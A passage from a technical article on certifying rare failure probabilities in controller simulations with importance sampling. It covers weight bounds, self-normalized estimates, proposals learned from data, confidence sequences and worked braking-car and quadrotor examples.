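| Only a lower bound on safe operation is available | 1 − ℓ, which is about 3/n at best |

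## Bounds for unbounded weights and self-normalized estimates

The inequalities in the previous section require an upper bound on the weights and an exact formula for each weight. But finished runs may come from a proposal such as N(4,1), whose weights are unbounded. Some scenario generators trained on recorded traffic or weather return only a score proportional to the nominal density, so the tester knows each weight only up to an unknown constant factor.

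### Replacing the ceiling with a second moment

Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, wanted to predict how a new decision rule would perform from data that an older rule had collected. They assumed no ceiling, only a finite mean squared weight

d₂ = E_q[w(X)²] = ∫ p(x)²/q(x) dx.

This is d₂, the exponentiated Rényi divergence of order 2. It equals 1 when p and q are the same and grows as they become more different. The variance of the weights is d₂ − 1.

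The bound comes from Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided form of Chebyshev's. An average falls λ or more below its mean with probability at most Var/(Var + λ²). Setting this equal to δ gives λ = √(Var·(1 − δ)/δ). The variance of μ̂ is at most E_q[w² 1{X ∈ F}]/n, which is at most d₂/n, so with probability at least 1 − δ

μ ≤ μ̂ + √( (1 − δ) d₂ / (δn) ).

Metelli and colleagues state this as a lower bound on an average reward. Giving every failure a reward of −1 turns it into the upper bound above.

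For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, d₂ is the exponential of the squared distance between their means. For N(4,1) against N(0,1) it is e¹⁶, or 8.9 million, and with 10,000 runs at 95% confidence the margin is 130. The resulting bound is valid but useless, since a probability can't exceed 1. In the two-region gust example, the sample mean of the squared weighted failures is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁹. Using that number instead of d₂ would give an upper bound of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is below the true μ of 2.64 × 10⁻⁴.

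The difference is that d₂ is computed from an integral over all inputs, not from the draws. Most of its value comes from gusts near −4, eight standard deviations below the proposal's mean. If the tester estimated d₂ from 10,000 draws, the result would typically be a few hundred.

The second moment can also be infinite. For normal distributions, it is finite only if the proposal's variance is more than half the nominal variance. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives an example at this limit, with a proposal variance of 1/2 and a nominal variance of 1, in which the usual variance-based error bound is infinite.

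For runs of many steps, Metelli and colleagues prove that d₂ is at most the largest single-step value raised to the power of the number of steps. If a standard normal disturbance is shifted by 0.3 at each of 200 steps, this bound is e¹⁸, or about 66 million. They call the general bound "ultraconservative" and estimate d₂ from samples instead. This is reasonable for their purpose because they use the margin as a penalty with adjustable strength, but the estimate doesn't provide the guarantee that a certified upper bound needs.

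### Too coarse for rare failures

A defensive mixture keeps d₂ small, because E_q[w²] = E_p[w] ≤ W_max. With half the draws from p, d₂ is at most 2. Even so, a million runs at 95% confidence leave a margin of

√(19 × 2/10⁶) ≈ 6.2 × 10⁻³.

A million crude Monte Carlo runs without a failure give an upper bound of 3.0 × 10⁻⁶, about two thousand times lower. The margin does not shrink with μ because the derivation replaces E_q[w² 1{X ∈ F}] with E_q[w²], which treats every input as a possible failure.

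Part of the margin comes from Cantelli's inequality, which allows for any distribution with the given variance. Weighted failures are never negative, so their average is much less likely to fall far below its mean than to rise far above it. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, prove a lower-tail inequality for non-negative variables that gives

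μ ≤ μ̂ + √( 2 ln(1/δ) E_q[w² 1{X ∈ F}] / n ).

Replacing the unknown expectation with d₂ = 2 lowers the margin to 3.5 × 10⁻³. The improvement is larger at high confidence because 2 ln(1/δ) replaces the factor (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the margin falls by a factor of 190.

No other inequality can give a much tighter bound from the same information. Suppose the proposal reaches a failure region in three of every million draws and the weight there is 577. The region has probability 1.7 × 10⁻³ under p but adds only 1 to d₂, so d₂ can equal 2 with weights close to 1 everywhere else. About 5% of experiments with a million runs miss the region. A tester who knows only that d₂ = 2 therefore can't report a valid 95% bound below about 1.7 × 10⁻³ after a million runs without a failure.

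The second moment is much more useful if the tester has also proved where failures can occur. Suppose all failures in the gust example lie at X ≥ 4 and the finished runs came from a normal proposal with mean 4 and standard deviation 0.8. The proposal's tail is thinner than the nominal one, so the weights grow without limit as X increases, and even the failure-set ceiling b is infinite. But the integral of p²/q over X ≥ 4 is finite, at 4.5 × 10⁻⁹. With 10,000 runs, the margin is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and a typical upper bound is 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, about 5% above μ.

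### Densities known up to a constant

Suppose the tester can calculate p̃(x) = c·p(x) but doesn't know c. Write v(x) = p̃(x)/q(x), which is c times the true weight. The self-normalized estimate is

μ̃ = Σ v(xᵢ) 1{xᵢ ∈ F} / Σ v(xᵢ).

The constant appears in both sums and cancels. The numerator is part of the denominator and no term is negative, so the self-normalized estimate always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the ordinary estimate can exceed 1.

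The self-normalized estimate is biased because it divides by a random sum of weights. With a single run, the weight cancels, so the estimate is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is then the proposal's failure rate, which is a half for N(4,1), instead of the true μ of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. The bias shrinks roughly as 1/n, and for the half-and-half mixture with 10,000 runs it is about 0.02% of μ.

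The guaranteed limits on the bias are much larger. *Uniform Race* (2026) quotes a 2017 result that limits it to 12d₂/n for functions between −1 and 1. With d₂ = 2 and 10,000 runs this is 0.0024, about 76 times μ in the one-region example. Metelli and colleagues derive a limit of √((d₂ − 1)/n), or 0.01, and combine it with Cantelli's inequality to bound μ by

μ̃ + 2√( (4 − 3δ) d₂ / (δn) ).

For d₂ = 2 and a million runs, the margin is 0.025, four times the margin for the ordinary estimate.

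Self-normalization doesn't help with a missed failure region. With the half-and-half mixture and the faulty gust model that cuts off at −3.5, the self-normalized estimate from 10,000 runs is about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ with a reported relative error of 3.6%, while μ is 2.64 × 10⁻⁴. With N(4,1) alone, the average weight is typically about half of what it should be, so dividing by it doubles the estimate to roughly 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is still only about a quarter of μ.

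The tester can also no longer check the average weight against a known value, because the average of v estimates c, which is unknown.

### Why half the draws should be safe

The proposal that makes the ordinary estimate exact draws only failures. It would be useless for the self-normalized estimate, which would always be 1 because its numerator and denominator would be the same sum.

The best proposal for large n instead has density proportional to p(x)|1{x ∈ F} − μ|. This expression equals p(x)(1 − μ) on the failure set and p(x)μ on the safe set, and it integrates to μ(1 − μ) over each. Each draw is therefore a failure with probability 1/2, however small μ is.

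Under this proposal every failure has weight 2μ and every safe run has weight 2(1 − μ). If K of the n runs fail, then for a rare failure

μ̃ ≈ μ K/(n − K).

With 10,000 runs, K is 5,000 give or take 50. More failures mean fewer safe runs, so K/(n − K) varies by about 2%. *Importance sampling the union of rare events* (2017) derives the general result, a relative error of 2(1 − μ)/√n. No proposal can achieve a smaller relative error for large n, and the ordinary estimate has about the same error with N(4,1). The safe draws are needed because the tester has to estimate the size of the safe part of p̃ as well as the failing part.

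*Towards Adaptive Self-Normalized Importance Samplers* (2025) says that researchers working on adaptive importance sampling almost always overlook this proposal. Once more than about half the draws fail, moving them further towards failures makes a self-normalized estimate worse.

### A bound from the shares of the weights

Kuzborskij and colleagues derived a confidence bound for self-normalized estimates that does not require the weights to be bounded or truncated. They studied a system that chooses actions, such as recommendations, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. They used data collected under one decision rule to compute a lower bound on the average reward of another.

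The argument starts from the Efron–Stein approach, which measures how much an estimate changes when a new run replaces an old one. Removing run k changes the self-normalized estimate by at most its share w(xₖ)/S, where S is the sum of the weights, and adding a replacement changes it by at most the replacement's share. No share can exceed 1, even if the weights are unbounded.

Let V be the sum over all runs of (old share + new share)², with each term averaged over the replacement and the draws after run k. Let U be the expected value of V. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within

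ε = √( 2(V + U) [ ln(1/δ) + ½ ln(1 + V/U) ] )

of its own expected value, provided that δ is at most e⁻², or 0.135.

The bias still has to be bounded. Write S₋ₖ for the sum of the weights without run k, and let

B = min( 1, 1/E[n/minₖ S₋ₖ] ).

Kuzborskij and colleagues show that the true average reward is at least B times the expected value of the estimate, where B is close to 1 when the two distributions are similar. Their full theorem subtracts another term to account for randomness in the situation, such as which user arrives. This term disappears if every run is an independent draw from a single proposal.

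The original proof of the bias bound contained a mistake. The corrected bound holds for any rewards between 0 and 1, although the corrected proof assumes that exactly one action earns the reward in each situation, which would rule out a simulator with many safe inputs. Removing run k's own weight from the denominator, which leaves S₋ₖ, cannot decrease that run's contribution to the estimate, and the remaining weights are independent of run k. The expected estimate is therefore at most the true average times n·E[1/S₋ₖ].

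To bound failures, let each safe run have a reward of 1. The average reward is then 1 − μ and its self-normalized estimate is 1 − μ̃, which gives

μ ≤ 1 − B·max(0, 1 − μ̃ − ε).

The tester has to calculate V, U and B from q. Kuzborskij and colleagues do this by drawing fresh inputs and calculating their weights until an empirical Bernstein bound shows that the simulation error is small. These checks use some of δ, but they don't require running the controller unless the proposal depends on the simulator's state. V and U involve only ratios of weights, so the unknown constant c cancels. B requires the true weights, so the bound alone doesn't solve the problem of an unknown c.

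It is also far too loose for rare failures. If p and q are the same, V and U are both 4/n, and at 95% confidence ε is 7.3/√n. Ten thousand clean crude runs then give an upper bound of 7.3%, compared with 0.03% from the binomial count. Going through the safe probability isn't the main cause. The tail inequality works in both directions, and if no failing weight exceeds b, then Jensen's inequality gives

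μ ≤ (1 + (b − 1)/n)(μ̃ + ε).

This direct upper bound still contains ε.

The next table compares 95% upper confidence bounds on the failure probability when a million runs from a half-and-half mixture produce no failures, with d₂ = 2.

| Method | Upper bound on μ |
|---|---|
| Self-normalized, Metelli and colleagues | 2.5 × 10⁻² |
| Self-normalized, Kuzborskij and colleagues | 9.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Ordinary estimate, Cantelli with d₂ | 6.2 × 10⁻³ |
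| Ordinary estimate, lower-tail inequality with d₂ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Ordinary estimate, Gaffke with the ceiling of 2 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Kuzborskij and colleagues designed their bound for choosing between decision rules with average rewards far from 0, and it worked well there. They first tested it on 10,000 synthetic records with an effective sample size of 655. The bound never exceeded the true value in 100 repetitions, and it was considerably tighter than the other finite-sample bounds for δ up to 0.1. They acknowledge that none of these bounds was tight. An asymptotic method came much closer to the true value but exceeded it too often when δ was small.

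They then used the bounds to choose among three candidate rules. On synthetic data, they identified the best rule in every trial using their bound, whereas a simpler Chebyshev bound was vacuous with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 records. On eight real datasets, the rules they chose using their bound earned 0.90 or 0.91 on average.

In these experiments, B was about 0.99 with 20,000 synthetic records. This reduces a lower bound on the average reward by only 1%, but it also means that an upper bound on the failure probability can't be below about 1%, so it can't confirm that failures are rarer than that.

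### Bounding the constant separately

A tester who doesn't know c can avoid self-normalization by splitting the problem in two. The failure probability is

μ = E_q[v(X) 1{X ∈ F}] / c.

Dividing an upper bound on the numerator by a lower bound on c gives an upper bound on μ, with δ split between the two bounds. Bounding the numerator requires an upper limit on v over the inputs that can fail, which the tester can calculate from p̃ and q without knowing c. The previous section's inequalities then apply.

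For the denominator, c is the average of p̃(x)/h(x) over draws from a distribution h, which the tester can choose to suit p. A lower bound on a non-negative average doesn't require an upper limit on the values being averaged. If h misses some of the inputs that p can produce, the average is too low, which makes the final bound on μ higher and therefore still valid. The tester can take millions of these draws because none of them requires running the controller.

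In the one-region gust example, suppose the tester knows only that p̃(x) = exp(−x²/2). A million draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 estimate c with a relative error of 0.07%. A 97.5% lower bound on c is therefore about 0.14% below c, which hardly affects the bound on μ.

Without a proof of where failures can occur, the ceiling on v must hold for all inputs. The usual defensive mixture can't be used, because computing the density of a mixture that contains p requires c. A component with a known density φ works instead, provided that p̃/φ has a known upper bound. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) analyses self-normalized estimates with such a component. It also studies a version that keeps the average weight in the denominator at or above a chosen number τ. That version requires knowing in advance that c is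 greater than τ.

### Sample sizes under general divergences

The margins based on d₂ are absolute, but an estimate of a rare failure probability must be accurate relative to μ. Its relative accuracy depends on how q compares with the distribution of failures, which is p restricted to F and rescaled.

*Beyond exponential tilting* sets out a version of the e^D sample size for this comparison. Chatterjee and Diaconis derived the original in *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015). In this version, D is the average of ln(w/μ) over failures drawn from p. With far fewer than e^D draws, the estimate is very probably well below μ. For draws from N(4,1) in the one-region gust example, D is 1.46, so e^D is about 4. With the second region, D is 27.4 and e^D is about 8 × 10¹¹. The tester needs to know the failure set to calculate D.

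Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, extend this kind of result to other measures of distance. An f-divergence averages a convex function f of the density ratio under the proposal. The faster f grows, the more a finite divergence says about large ratios. Up to constants, the number of draws needed for relative accuracy ε is as follows:

| Divergence D with a known limit | Draws needed |
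|---|---|
| Total variation, where f grows linearly | No finite number is enough in general |
| Kullback–Leibler, f(t) = t ln t | exp(constant × D/ε)/ε |
| Chi-square, f(t) = (t − 1)² | D/ε² |
| Any divergence with f growing faster than t² | 1/ε² for small ε |

They also prove lower bounds showing that, in the worst case, no estimator can improve on these rates. Their more detailed result uses the whole distribution of the ratio. For a failing input, let r = w/μ, and let A(M) be the average of min(r, M) over failures drawn from p. The ordinary importance-sampling estimate is within a fraction ε of μ with probability 1 − δ if

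A(M)/M ≤ εδ/6 and n ≥ constant × M/ε.

(The printed theorem omits the division by M, which the general theorem behind it includes.) The same condition works even when the variance is infinite. Splitting the runs into groups and taking the median of the group averages replaces the 1/δ in the sample size with ln(1/δ).

This result doesn't make rare failures easier to certify. For 10% accuracy at δ = 0.05, the condition gives about 66,000 runs times an unspecified constant in the one-region example, compared with 9,000 runs from Chebyshev's inequality. In the two-region example, it gives about 10¹⁸ runs times the constant. If the tester knows only that the weights are at most W, r can be as large as W/μ, and the required number of runs grows in proportion to W/μ, as it did for the bounds with a ceiling.

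The self-normalized version adds the same kind of condition for p itself. The tester can check this condition in advance, because the probability under p of a weight above M is the uncovered mass u(M) from the truncation discussion. For N(4,1), the condition gives about 4.5 × 10¹⁰ runs times a constant just to estimate the denominator accurately, while Chebyshev's inequality with d₂ = e¹⁶ gives 1.8 × 10¹⁰ runs. The new theory helps most when d₂ is infinite. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) notes that sharp finite-sample guarantees for self-normalized quantities usually assume bounded weights or finite higher moments.

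Block and Shetty also give an estimator better suited to upper bounds, which takes a high quantile of the observed ratios instead of their average. With enough draws, it is at least (1 − ε) times the true value with high probability, but it may be too high by a factor of M. M must be large enough that failures with r above M make up at most about a fraction ε of the failure probability. The number of draws required is proportional to M ln(1/δ)/ε, which for small ε can be far fewer than a two-sided estimate requires. However, choosing M again requires a limit on how much of μ comes from failures with very large weights, including any that the proposal has never reached.

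## Keeping the bound valid when the proposal is learned from data

The fixed-sample inequalities assume that the tester chose the proposal before the first run. In practice the proposal usually comes from a search for failures that uses cross-entropy, reinforcement learning or a fitted surrogate model, and the search consists of simulation runs. If the tester reuses those runs to compute the bound, the bound can be wrong nearly every time.

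### Counting the search twice

Suppose the simulator has a million equally likely scenarios, of which 1,000 fail, so μ = 10⁻³. The tester makes 10,000 crude runs and finds about ten failures. The new proposal q̂ draws half its scenarios from p and spreads the other half evenly over those ten failures. Each of the ten then has weight 10⁻⁶/(0.5 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.05), or 2 × 10⁻⁵, and every other scenario has weight 2.

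If the tester treats the 10,000 search runs as draws from q̂, the ten failures add almost nothing to the estimate. Gaffke's 95% bound with W = 2 is then 6.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is below μ. The bound is about the same in practically every experiment, so it is almost always wrong.

A valid weight depends only on the input, but here a run gets a small weight because it failed. The tester built q̂ to cover every scenario that failed, so no failure in the search can have weight 2. The search therefore looks as if each of its 10,000 runs could have revealed an undiscovered failure and none did.

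Pooling new runs with the original ones reduces the error but does not remove it. If the tester makes 10,000 further runs from q̂ and pools them with the first 10,000, the bound falls below μ in about 45% of experiments. A bound computed from the new runs alone falls below μ in about 4%, which is within the permitted 5%.

### Certifying on fresh runs

The simplest remedy is to freeze the proposal once the search for it ends and compute the bound only from later runs. Conditional on the search results, the proposal is then a fixed distribution and the new runs are independent draws from it. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every possible search outcome, so it holds with at least that probability overall. The search can use any method, including an engineer's intuition.

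Before the certification runs, the tester also has to fix everything else that affects the bound: the share α, the ceiling, any truncation level, the number of runs and the inequality. Dietrich and colleagues fix their mixture before certifying, but they don't state explicitly that they left the exploration runs out of the bound, or say how they chose α = 0.15 for the quadrotor. Choosing α by comparing bounds computed from the certification runs would invalidate their stated confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶.

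How many runs to use for the search depends on which part of the bound is largest. With the half-and-half mixture and nothing proved about the controller, most of the bound is the 3W/n allowance for unseen failures. Using half of 10,000 runs for the search doubles that allowance from 6 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.2 × 10⁻³, and a better proposal can't undo that increase. Using a tenth of the runs raises the allowance by only 11%.

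If the tester has proved a small failure-set ceiling, sampling error matters more and the search can save more runs than it uses. In the one-region gust example, moving the proposal's centre from 3 to 4 halves the variance, as doubling the number of certification runs would. Moving it from 3.8 to 4 reduces the variance by only about 5%, so the search should stop once the centre is roughly right.

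One published rule for splitting samples between the pilot run and the final estimate is a poor guide here. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* derives it for proposals fitted by kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each of N pilot samples. Balancing the error limits for d inputs gives about N^(2/(d+4)) final draws, or about 40 for one input and 10,000 pilot samples, ignoring constants. The paper calls this allocation inefficient and recommends a defensive mixture instead.

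### Letting the proposal change between runs

Fresh runs waste whatever the search learned about μ. A tester can keep the search runs by giving each one the weight for the distribution that actually produced it. Let qᵢ be the proposal for run i, chosen using only runs 1 to i − 1, and let Zᵢ = (p(xᵢ)/qᵢ(xᵢ)) 1{xᵢ ∈ F}. Then

E[Zᵢ | earlier runs] = ∫_F (p(x)/qᵢ(x)) qᵢ(x) dx = μ.

The runs are no longer independent, but each Zᵢ still has mean μ given the earlier runs. The running sum of the errors Zᵢ − μ is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given the earlier runs, is its current value.

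Betting bounds need no further conditions. The weight ceiling Wᵢ may now differ from run to run, so the simplest approach is to leave Zᵢ unscaled and multiply the capital by 1 + λᵢ(u − Zᵢ), where u is the candidate value for μ. The bet λᵢ can be as large as 1/(Wᵢ − u), so the tester must know Wᵢ before the draw. Mixing at least a share 1 − α of p into every proposal guarantees Wᵢ ≤ 1/(1 − α). The sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality also remains valid, because its proof treats runs one at a time. However, Gaffke's theorem and the empirical Bernstein bound assume independent runs.

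In the million-scenario example, the search runs came from p, so their correct weight is 1. A typical experiment has ten failures of weight 1 from the search, followed by five failures of weight 2 and about 5,000 of negligible weight. A constant bet of 0.25, chosen in advance, gives an upper bound of 1.9 × 10⁻³ from all 20,000 runs. Gaffke's bound on the fresh runs alone is typically 2.1 × 10⁻³, so keeping the search runs helps only slightly here.

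Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, prove the general result for systems that choose actions and collect rewards. Their theorem lets a learning algorithm update the choice probabilities after every observation, and it needs no ceiling on the weights. This is less useful for rare failures, because their upper bound comes from weighting the complementary outcome, here the safe runs, and so can't go below about 3/n. To bound rare failures directly, the tester should divide each weighted failure by the ceiling on the weights and bet on the result, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) does for adaptively chosen experiments on the internals of neural networks.

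Some search runs have no usable importance weight because an input picked by optimization has no density to put in the denominator. For example, Dietrich and colleagues' exploration sometimes picks an input at random but otherwise takes the one with the best score. Waudby-Smith and colleagues exclude such deterministic choices for the same reason.

Many adaptive methods work in rounds and average the estimates at the end. Owen and Zhou (2019), in *The square root rule for adaptive importance sampling*, warn against weighting each round by the inverse of its sample variance. If two crude Monte Carlo rounds of equal size have one and four failures, this weighting gives an average of 1.6 failures per round instead of 2.5. A round with no failures has zero sample variance and would receive all the weight. The weighting therefore biases the estimate downwards, which Owen and Zhou call especially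 undesirable for a rare adverse event.

Owen and Zhou recommend combining the rounds with fixed weights proportional to √k for round k. If the variance of a round falls like k^(−y) with y anywhere between 0 and 1, the combined estimate has at most 9/8 of the lowest achievable variance. The estimate stays unbiased, but the tester still needs one of the bounds above. Owen and Zhou also discuss AMIS (adaptive multiple importance sampling), in which the weight of an early round can depend on later observations. This dependence makes it hard to prove even that the estimate converges to the right value, so a tester shouldn't use AMIS weights in a martingale bound.

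### Stopping when the bound passes the target

A tester with a target to meet will be tempted to stop as soon as the bound falls below it. Suppose the target is 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ and μ is just above it. With crude sampling, the 95% Clopper–Pearson bound falls below the target after about 10,000 runs with no failures, 15,800 with one or 21,000 with two. A tester who would stop at any of these three points will wrongly pass the system in about 9% of experiments. Allowing up to four failures raises this to 12%, and with no limit on failures the probability approaches 100%.

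A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of bounds U₁, U₂, … such that

P(μ > Uₙ for any n) ≤ δ.

With an ordinary bound, this guarantee holds separately for each n. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) builds such sequences from importance-weighted data by betting. It replaces Markov's inequality with Ville's, under which a non-negative martingale starting at 1 has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. The tester can so stop at any time, continue after a disappointing result, or report the lowest bound reached so far.

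Keeping the bound valid takes a moderate number of extra runs. The table shows how many crude runs it takes to pass the target of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. The confidence sequence uses a constant bet of 0.75.

| Failures so far | Clopper–Pearson, n fixed in advance | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 13,300 |
| 1 | 15,800 | 19,500 |
| 2 | 21,000 | 25,600 |
| 4 | 30,500 | 38,000 |

Betting everything would reduce the first entry to 10,000, but a single failure would then reduce the gambler's wealth to zero permanently. Waudby-Smith and colleagues suggest bets that shrink roughly as 1/√(t ln t), where t is the run number, so the bets don't depend on a planned sample size.

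Karampatziakis and colleagues assumed that one fixed policy collected all the data, but the later theorem does not need this assumption. A tester can therefore improve the proposal while monitoring the bound. But repairing the controller changes F, so the tester must then start a new sequence with its own share of δ.

### Dividing δ

A tester who tries several proposals has to divide δ among them, as when applying several inequalities to the same data. If the region probability is estimated, the tester has to set aside a share of δ for that estimate too.

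In the gust example, having to estimate the region's probability loosens the bound slightly, as does planning to try several regions. The tester drew only inputs with X ≥ 3, and 235 of 10,000 runs failed. With the region's probability known exactly, the 95% upper bound on μ was 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. Suppose the tester instead estimates that probability from ten million draws from p, of which 13,500 land in the region. Splitting δ = 0.05 into 0.01 for the region's probability and 0.04 for the failure rate within it gives upper bounds of 1.38 × 10⁻³ and 2.63%, whose product is 3.6 × 10⁻⁵. If the tester planned to try five regions, each part of δ must also be divided by five, which raises the bound to 3.8 × 10⁻⁵.

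Dividing δ among attempts loosens the bound more when there are no failures, because the bound is then proportional to ln(1/δ). Splitting δ = 0.05 equally among five attempts raises it from 3.0W/n to 4.6W/n. If the tester doesn't know how many attempts there will be, attempt k can get 6δ/(π²k²), since these shares add up to δ over all k. The tenth attempt would then have a bound of 8.1W/n with no failures, even if the earlier attempts were abandoned, because abandoned attempts still use up their shares.

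The same accounting applies to methods that split the input space while they run. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) does this for ordinary programs. It sets a maximum number of regions in advance and divides the statistical part of δ by that maximum. A separate part of δ covers errors in the estimated region probabilities. Dividing 0.05 among at most 100 regions raises ln(1/δ) for each region from 3.0 to 7.6. If the method can stop at any time, the bounds on the region probabilities must also be valid at any time.

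### When the proposal's density is itself an estimate

A learned proposal, such as a kernel density estimate, often has a density that can be computed exactly. If the certification runs are drawn from the fitted density q̂, the weight p/q̂ is correct, and a poor fit only increases the variance.

The trouble starts when the draws come from a process with an unknown density q, such as a Markov chain or a generative model, and the tester fits q̂ to its output for use in the weights. The weighted failures then have mean

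∫_F p(x) (q(x)/q̂(x)) dx

instead of μ. If q̂ is 20% too high throughout the failure set, the estimate is 17% too low, and more runs don't help. Even when q is a normal distribution with its centre at the edge of the failure set, fitting it to 100 draws typically gives a standard deviation that is off by 7%. The density near the centre is then off by about as much.

The tester can avoid this by drawing new inputs from q̂. Otherwise, the tester must prove that q̂ ≤ (1 + ε)q on every input that can fail, and multiply the bound by 1 + ε. If the tester uses a defensive mixture, some of the inputs must actually be drawn from p, because only adding p to the formula for q̂ limits the calculated weights without correcting their mean.

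*Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* covers the safer case, in which the draws come from q̂. It limits the average error over many repetitions of both the fitting and the sampling. Let D be the expected total difference between q̂ and the density it is meant to match, ∫|q̂ − p*|. If p* is close to the zero-variance proposal, the average error is at most about

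(μ/√n) (1 + (4nD)^(1/3))^(3/2).

With n = 10,000 and D = 0.1 this is 69% of μ, and with unlimited runs it is still 63%. Using Markov's inequality to turn an average error into a 95% bound multiplies it by 20. The result would not usefully limit how far the estimate could fall below μ unless D were under about 6 × 10⁻⁴. The tester can't calculate D anyway, because p* depends on the unknown failure set.

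The theory shows that, under favourable conditions, D for a kernel density estimate shrinks like N^(−2/(d+4)). Halving it therefore takes about six times as many pilot samples for one input and 720 times as many for 15 inputs. The paper also shows that, without a defensive component, the error cannot be guaranteed to shrink like 1/√n for all target distributions. Adding such a component restores this rate, and the poor fit then only inflates the variance. These results help in designing a proposal, but a certified bound comes from freezing q̂ and applying a fixed-sample inequality to fresh draws.

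### Signs of trouble in a report

A reviewer can often spot these mistakes from the description of the experiment.

| Mistake | What the reviewer would see |
|---|---|
| Search runs counted again | The bound uses every simulation in the project, with no date or random seed separating search from certification |
| Later density applied to earlier runs | One density formula for all rounds, or crude runs with weights other than 1 |
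| Optimized inputs included | The search picks the "best" next input, with no probability for that choice |
| Stopping on the result | An oddly specific number of runs, a bound just below the target and a fixed-sample formula |
| δ not divided | Several proposals or restarts, each with a 95% bound, and only the lowest in the summary |
| Rounds weighted by sample variance | Rounds with few failures dominate the average, or rounds with none get special treatment |
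| Estimated density in the weights | Draws from one program and densities from another fitted to its output |

For a closer check, the reviewer needs a log of every run's input, the proposal used, its density and the outcome. The reviewer can then recompute the weights and confirm that each proposal existed before the tester sampled from it. A log can't reveal attempts that the tester left out, so the tester should record the frozen proposal, the stopping rule and the share of δ with the reviewer before each certification attempt begins.

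## What bounded weights can certify without knowledge of the failure region

In April 2026, Dietrich and colleagues combined a search for failures, a defensive mixture and the empirical Bernstein bound into one method. They reported tighter upper bounds than crude Monte Carlo in two control problems where roughly one run in a hundred fails. If failures are a thousand times rarer, most of this advantage disappears, and a general argument shows that no choice of proposal can restore it.

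### A braking car and a quadrotor

The method takes a set of initial conditions that are safe according to a simplified model and estimates how often they lead to failure in a more accurate simulator. It first fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome at untested inputs and how uncertain each prediction is. Most search runs test uncertain inputs near the predicted boundary between safe and failing. It then encloses the predicted failures in a flat-sided region and uses the uniform distribution on that region as the part of the mixture that targets failures.

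In the first problem, a car brakes behind another. The simplified model assumed a deceleration of 8 m/s², but the simulator allowed only 3 m/s², so some combinations of distance and speed that the model classed as safe led to a collision within ten seconds. These failures occupied a thin strip at the edge of the model's safe set. The failure probability was estimated at 0.00845 from a hundred million crude runs. As the number of runs N grew, the gap between the importance-sampling bound and this value shrank at a rate of nearly 1/N, compared with about 1/√N for the binomial bound from crude runs.

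The second problem involved a quadrotor with 12 state variables. During a five-second flight, it had to stay below 1.5 m and, after the first second, above 0.92 m. With a million runs, α = 0.15 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the method gave an upper bound of 0.0138, while crude sampling gave 0.0143. The reference value from a hundred million crude runs was 0.0137.

The reported 0.0138 is at the favourable end of what the method should produce. Even if the failure-seeking distribution were exactly p restricted to the failure set, a typical sample would give

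0.0137 + 0.00017 + 0.00004 = 0.0139,

where the second number is the sampling term and the third is the range term. The learned region missed some failures, which should raise the bound a little further. Rounding and a slightly lucky sample could explain the difference. The misprinted version of the theorem can't be the source of the number, because it would give about 0.0205.

Importance sampling still improves on crude sampling, which would need about seven million runs to match a bound of 0.0139. This comparison doesn't count the runs spent on the search.

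### Does the variance vanish?

Dietrich and colleagues attribute the 1/N rate to the variance of the weighted failures, which approaches zero when the proposal matches the failure region. With a defensive mixture, the variance doesn't approach zero, because part of the sample still comes from p.

Suppose the failure-seeking distribution is perfect, so that it equals p restricted to F. A share π = α + (1 − α)μ of all draws then fail, each with weight μ/π, and the rest contribute zero. The variance of a single weighted failure is

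σ² = μ²(1 − π)/π,

or about μ²(1 − α)/α when failures are rare. It reaches zero only at α = 1, which removes the protection against unknown failures. For α = 0.15, the standard deviation of a single run is about 2.4 times μ, however good the search was.

The bound must therefore eventually approach μ at the ordinary 1/√N rate. The 1/N rate comes from the range term, which dominates at first. In the braking problem with α = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the range term would stay larger than the sampling term until about two million runs, even with a perfect failure-seeking distribution. The crude binomial bound also shrinks like 1/N while the sample contains few or no failures.

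Fixing the number of draws from each component, as Hesterberg advises, would remove most of this variance. The empirical Bernstein formula wouldn't give a tighter bound, though, because the pooled sample variance still includes the difference between the two components.

### The same settings with rarer failures

The table shows results for lower failure probabilities, with a million runs, α = 0.15 and δ = 10⁻⁶ held fixed. The results assume a perfect failure-seeking distribution and a typical sample.

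| True μ | Crude runs, Clopper–Pearson | Mixture, empirical Bernstein | Mixture, Gaffke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.16 × 10⁻³ | 1.05 × 10⁻³ | 1.02 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.41 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.16 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

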